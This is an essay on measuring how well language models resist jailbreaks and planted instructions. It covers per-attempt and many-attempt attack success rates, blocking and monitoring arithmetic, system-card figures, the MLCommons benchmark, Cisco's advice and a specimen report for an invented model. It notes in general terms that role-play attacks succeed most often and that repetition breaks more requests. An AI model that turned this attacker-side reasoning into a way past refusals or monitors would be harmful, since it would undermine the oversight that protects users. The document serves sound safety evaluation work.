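When attackers share techniques, the number of people searching can matter more than any one attacker's budget. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance per week of finding a technique that works, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will succeed within a week. Anyone they share it with can skip the search.

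How long a technique keeps working also matters. If a technique is published and 1,000 people each use it to get ten answers a day, they get 30,000 answers in three days. One person who keeps it secret and uses it at the same rate for 100 days gets 1,000. Publication increases the number of users, but it also lets the developer learn what to fix. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response programme that works on new findings around the clock. A developer who blocked the published technique within one day instead of three would prevent two thirds of the 30,000 answers, although finding the technique in the first place would be no harder.

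Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that accounts for reuse. It adds up scores for how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique gets the full score for availability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person has reported it confidentially. A technique that took months to find becomes easy to obtain as soon as somebody posts it, so a rating based on the effort of the first discovery would then be out of date.

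### Attackers who must avoid notice

A common argument against large values of k is that the most dangerous people must avoid attention. Someone planning a serious attack may fear investigation much more than losing an account, and every failed attempt could leave a record. On this view, a success rate over five or ten attempts is more realistic than one over 10,000.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages. In the blocking model, the chance of getting R separate answers before a block is S^R, if only failures lead to blocks. With p = 1% and q = 5%, the chance of getting five answers is about 1 in 7,500, so even a fairly weak blocking system could stop an attacker who relied on luck for every answer.

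The argument is much weaker against someone who already has a universal jailbreak. With p = 90% and the same q, the chance of getting twenty answers before a block is about 90%, because the attacker rarely fails. Since this attacker also needs few attempts, a low limit on attempts protects poorly against a technique that somebody else has already found, though it works well against repetition.

Monitoring can still help if it examines successful answers as well as failed attempts. If each successful answer also had a 5% chance of leading to a block, the chance of getting all twenty answers would fall from 90% to 34%. The monitor would have to detect harmful answers that the model and its other filters had let through.

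## What do developers and testers report, and what should they?

A company that releases a new model usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Recent cards include more information about repeated attacks than older ones did. But each company chooses its own tests, attempt limits and judges, so readers can rarely compare figures across cards.

### System cards

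OpenAI used to give each model a single score. For the GPT-5.2 card, it applied known jailbreak techniques to requests from StrongREJECT, after removing the requests that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Removing them makes differences between models easier to see, but it also lowers the score of any model that fails on some requests. A model that fails on 10 of 300 requests scores 96.7%, but the same model scores 90% if the tester drops 200 requests that every model passes. In the card, OpenAI also attributed some of one model's errors to the grader, its term for the judge.

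The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes two jailbreak tests, both run on the model without the filters that protect the public product. In one, OpenAI sent Astra a fixed set of prompts written by attacking models and reported the share it refused, with a 95% confidence interval. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The attackers had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to do badly. The test is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks, but it probably exaggerates Astra's lead over the earlier models, because nobody had searched as hard for prompts that defeat Astra.

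The other test uses attackers that adapt during a conversation. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if none of them gets unsafe help, so the published curve plots 100% minus ASR@n. The judge scores whether a response could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

Most of the other published curves concern planted instructions (prompt injection) and don't measure whether a model refuses a harmful request from its user. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer, the figures were 0.3% and 10.0%. If every scenario had had a 0.7% chance per attempt, 200 attempts would have succeeded in about 75% of them. The much lower 17.5% means the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

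The card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, separates results by task, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that no attack worked in the coding tests, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The coding result alone would greatly overstate the model's robustness when operating a computer this way.

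The table compares some of the more recent results.

| Model and test | Result | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreak prompts | share refused, with 95% interval | one score for each set | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak conversations | share that resist every attempt | curve over several budgets | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, planted instructions (Gray Swan) | 8.5% succeed | 15 | no |
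| Claude Opus 5, planted instructions (Gray Swan) | 2.0% succeed | 15 | no |
| Claude Fable 5, planted instructions in coding | 0.41% succeed | 200 per scenario | yes |

Gray Swan, a security company, runs the test in the third and fourth rows and estimates the any-success rate for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which gives 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside test with the same number of attempts is the best basis for comparing companies, but 2.0% and 8.5% are comparable only if the attacks and safeguards were also the same. OpenAI's figure is for a version with safeguards on, tested with 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026.

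The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

The Fable 5 figure shows why developers should report how they combine attempts as well as how many they make. Digital Applied (2026) lists 0.41% for Fable 5 beside "200 attempts/scenario", and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, the share of scenarios with at least one success could be as high as 56%.

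Google's reports give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* presents its automated safety results as increases or decreases in performance. A reader who learns that a score improved by two percentage points can't tell whether failures fell from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%. According to the card, these results don't come from human evaluation or red teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards.

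### Which version, and which safeguards?

A success rate applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards, and both can change in the weeks before release. In October 2026, the outside tester SecureBio received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and tested them with requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, an early variant rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

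Every variant with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed the problem, while testing only the early variant would have made the product look far weaker than it was. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse.

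Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. The chat product and the API therefore need separate figures.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, tries to make results comparable by testing every system the same way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, covers eight open-weight models. The testers sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. They report results for eleven techniques, after dropping a twelfth because the automated evaluator couldn't handle it.

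The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the percentage of safe responses to plain requests minus the percentage under attack. Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and was 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

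A negative gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. The model may have failed to understand a disguised request, or the evaluator may have failed to understand a disguised answer. The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when it is harmless. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

An earlier version had a larger average gap, 19.8 points for text-only systems. MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models tested in that version did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. The models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed between versions, so the smaller gap in v1.0 is not evidence that models have improved.

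The benchmark's main weakness for measuring probabilistic refusals is that the paper describes no repeated sampling, even though it acknowledges that attack success rates vary with randomness in the model and the evaluator. The baseline figures are consistent with a single response per request. Every published rate corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 192, the total from sending 24 requests once to each of eight models. For example, the 1.56% rate for violent crimes is three responses.

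Each model's baseline therefore depends on one response to each of 264 requests. At a rate near the average of 11%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points, which is larger than the gap for GPT-OSS 120B. The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, so a model can earn it on the baseline only if it gives no unsafe responses. Even that result is compatible with a true rate of 1.1%.

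The rate under attack is an average over techniques, so it describes an attacker who picks one at random and tries once. An attacker who knew the success rate of each technique would start with role-play, because role-play and template attacks worked 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks, direct commands and small changes to the text worked 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

The evaluator's errors are harder to interpret. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate throughout the benchmark, even a model that gave only safe responses would have scored about 38% unsafe, yet the average under attack was 18.65%. The labelled responses must therefore have differed from those in the benchmark, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals, so nobody can use the published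 error rates to correct the results.

The errors could also affect the gap. A false positive rate about 8.5 points higher on responses to attacks than on responses to plain requests would be enough to produce the whole 7.57-point gap. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes errors common to all of them, but it acknowledges that errors may differ between models and attacks. The next version should have more human labels, a new evaluator and smaller margins of error.

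### Cisco and the length of an attack

MLCommons sends each attack as a single message. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), a report on 15 models, argues that this design systematically understates the risk from attackers who keep a conversation going, and it makes the same criticism of HarmBench and TrustLLM. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need more testing and protection. The argument is still sound, because a model that refuses one message may comply after several.

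Cisco recommends three practices:

- publish success rates by family of attack strategy with every model release;
- make deployment depend on whether results have worsened for the three leading attack procedures and types of content;
- have a person review any model whose rates under different kinds of attack, such as single messages and conversations, differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The 15-point rule is simple to apply, but it measures relative risk poorly. If a model's attack success rate goes from 1% to 15%, attacks work fifteen times as often but the change doesn't trigger a review, while going from 40% to 56% does. Longer attacks also give the attacker more chances. If a single message works 5% of the time, five independent messages would succeed at least once 23% of the time, a difference of about 18 points from repetition alone. To measure what the conversation adds, a tester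 would have to compare a five-turn attack with five separate attempts.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Researchers have proposed many other rules for reporting. The table sets the main ones beside the purpose that each fits best.

| Recommendation | Basis | Fits best |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3, or at least 10, responses per request | Larsen's resampling tests | sorting requests by their usual outcome |
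| More than 5 judge verdicts | Monteuuis and colleagues' rule that all verdicts must agree | finding out how unsure the judge is |
| A curve over attack budgets | comparisons by He and colleagues; recent system cards | deciding on release |
| Equal budgets for every attack | Chouldechova and colleagues; He and colleagues | comparing attacks |
| A stated threat model | Chouldechova and colleagues | every purpose |
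| Rates by attack strategy | Cisco | finding what got worse between versions |
| Margins of error before detailed results for each model | MLCommons | comparing models |

The numbers of responses seem to conflict because they serve different purposes. Three or ten responses can be enough to show whether a model mostly refuses a request, but they provide little evidence of how it would withstand a persistent attacker. One response to each of many requests may be best for comparing two models' average rates, but a decision about whether to release a model needs many attempts at each of the most dangerous requests.

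Collecting several verdicts on each response leaves less money for collecting repeated responses. Ten responses with six verdicts each take 60 calls to the judge, enough to assess 60 different responses once each. Extra verdicts are therefore best kept for a small sample.

Reports can also confuse readers by using k for both the number of verdicts that must all agree and the number of attempts allowed. A larger k lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second. A table headed "k = 10" could mean either, and a reader who guesses wrong will misjudge both the direction and the size of the bias.

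Deciding which of two attacks is better requires giving them equal budgets, as the comparison of 392 responses with one response showed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has no reason to limit a strong attack to a weak one's budget. The developer needs to know how often the assumed attacker could succeed with the best available method. A curve of success rate against budget for each attack serves both purposes, because a reader can compare the attacks at the same budget or find the highest success rate at the assumed attacker's budget.

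Comparing models over time requires running the same requests and attacks on every version. Judging current risk requires new attacks, because developers train against the failures a fixed test finds, which gradually makes the test less useful. To handle this, OpenAI retests old jailbreaks and also runs newer attackers. Reports should list the two kinds of result separately, because an average would hide the failures of a model that resists every old attack but not the new ones.

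Stating a threat model is compatible with all the other recommendations. It also settles most of the disagreements, because it specifies how many attempts matter, whether the attacker adapts and which safeguards should be on.

### A specimen report

A useful report can fit on one page. This one is for an invented model called Alder 3. The attacks are rewordings chosen at random, each attempt costs 2 cents, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The requests fall into only four groups to make the arithmetic easy to check.

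| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Alder 3, version of 1 December, default settings, production filters on |
| Attacker | one person with a paid account who rewords the request each time, doesn't learn from failures and stops after 100 attempts; the provider closes no accounts |
| Test | 200 requests, 100 attempts at each, a new conversation for every attempt |
| Per-attempt rate (ASR@1) | 4.4% (2.9–5.9%) |
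| ASR@10 | 18.9% (14.7–23.0%) |
| ASR@100 | 40% (33–47%) |
| ASR@100 from repeating the plain request | 15% (10–20%) |
| Spread of p: successes in 100 attempts | none for 120 requests, 2 for 40, 10 for 30, 50 for 10 |
| Censored requests | 120; p for any one of them could be up to 3.0% |
| Judge | flagged 1,020 responses, of which people confirmed 880; people also found 2 harmful responses in a random 500 that it had not flagged |
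| Median cost of a success | more than 100 attempts (over $2) |
| Cost to break a quarter of the requests | 19 attempts at each ($0.38) |
| Mean cost, capped at 100 attempts | 68 attempts ($1.36) |

The success rates use the formula of Chen and colleagues, averaged over the 200 requests. The intervals treat each request as one cluster.

The developer can use the line on the spread of p to decide where to start. Ten requests produced 500 of the 880 successes, so fixing the model's refusals on those ten would more than halve the per-attempt rate, to 1.9%. But ASR@100 would fall only from 40% to 35%, because the other 70 vulnerable requests would still succeed within 100 attempts.

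Human review changes the result substantially. The judge wrongly flagged about 0.7% of failed attempts. If those errors were spread evenly, they would have made about 63 of the 120 unbroken requests look broken, and the unreviewed ASR@100 would have been about 71%. The number of missed successes is less certain. Two misses in 500 suggest that the judge missed about 76 harmful responses in the whole test, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 270. Some of these could belong to the 120 requests with no confirmed success, so the true ASR@100 may be somewhat above 40%.

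The tester can calculate the capped mean without using the order in which successes occurred. If c of n attempts succeeded in random order, the first success comes at attempt (n + 1)/(c + 1) on average. That is 33.7 for the requests with two successes, 9.2 for those with ten and 2.0 for those with fifty. The 120 censored requests count as 100 each.

The report gives no figure for 1,000 attempts, because that figure would depend mostly on the 120 unbroken requests. A tester who adds one should label it a forecast and state the assumed distribution of p.

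### What such a report would cost

The 20,000 attempts on Alder 3 would cost $400, plus the cost of the judge calls. People would have to read 1,520 responses, which would take about 51 hours at two minutes each. Their time is therefore likely to cost more than the computation, especially in fields such as biology, where reviewers need expert knowledge. Requiring six verdicts on every response would raise the number of judge calls from 20,000 to 120,000 without removing the need for human review.

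For long agent tasks, the same design would cost $60,000 at the $3 per attempt estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. A tester could reduce the cost by stopping at the first confirmed success on each request, or by continuing only a random sample of the unbroken requests to 100 attempts. Either choice would give less detail about the spread of p.

These sums are small for the largest developers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is more than $700,000. A large developer could also take much of the information in the specimen from records of tests it already runs. An academic group or a small company would find the cost harder to bear. For them, a report with fewer requests and intervals that show the uncertainty is better than a single percentage that looks precise.

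Time may limit testers more than money does. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Once OpenAI had changed the refusals, any results from the early variant no longer applied to the product. Testers can't realistically run a full test on every variant on that schedule. They could run a small fixed test on each variant, then run the full test on the release candidate and again after launch.

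### Could the results help attackers?

Detailed results can help attackers find the weakest model and the attack that works best on it. MLCommons treats publication as irreversible and judges each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It withholds the attack prompts, the code, the names of the specific techniques, and each model's results broken down by type of harm or attack. It publishes each model's overall grade and gap, but gives the finer breakdowns only as averages over all eight models. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the rest under controlled conditions.

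This conflicts with Cisco's advice to publish success rates by strategy for every release. The risk depends on whether a developer can still fix the problem. A company can patch a hosted model before publishing a weakness, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model. MLCommons tested only open-weight models.

Withholding results also prevents buyers from choosing the model that is safest for their own use, and outsiders from checking the tester's work. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish more than averages across all the models.

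Keeping details of the judge secret involves a similar trade-off. MLCommons publishes its evaluator's scoring rules and error rates but withholds the underlying models and prompts, so that developers can't train their systems to satisfy the evaluator without making them safer. This also prevents outsiders from rerunning the benchmark.

Almost nothing in the specimen report raises these concerns. The number of attempts, the intervals, the judge's errors and the number of censored requests don't tell anyone how to carry out an attack. The spread of p shows that ten requests are weak but doesn't identify them. An attacker does learn that repeating a request helps, since 100 attempts break nine times as many requests as one attempt does, but anyone can discover that by asking again. There are strong reasons to keep working prompts and a particular model's weak points secret, but they are poor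 reasons to leave out the number of attempts.
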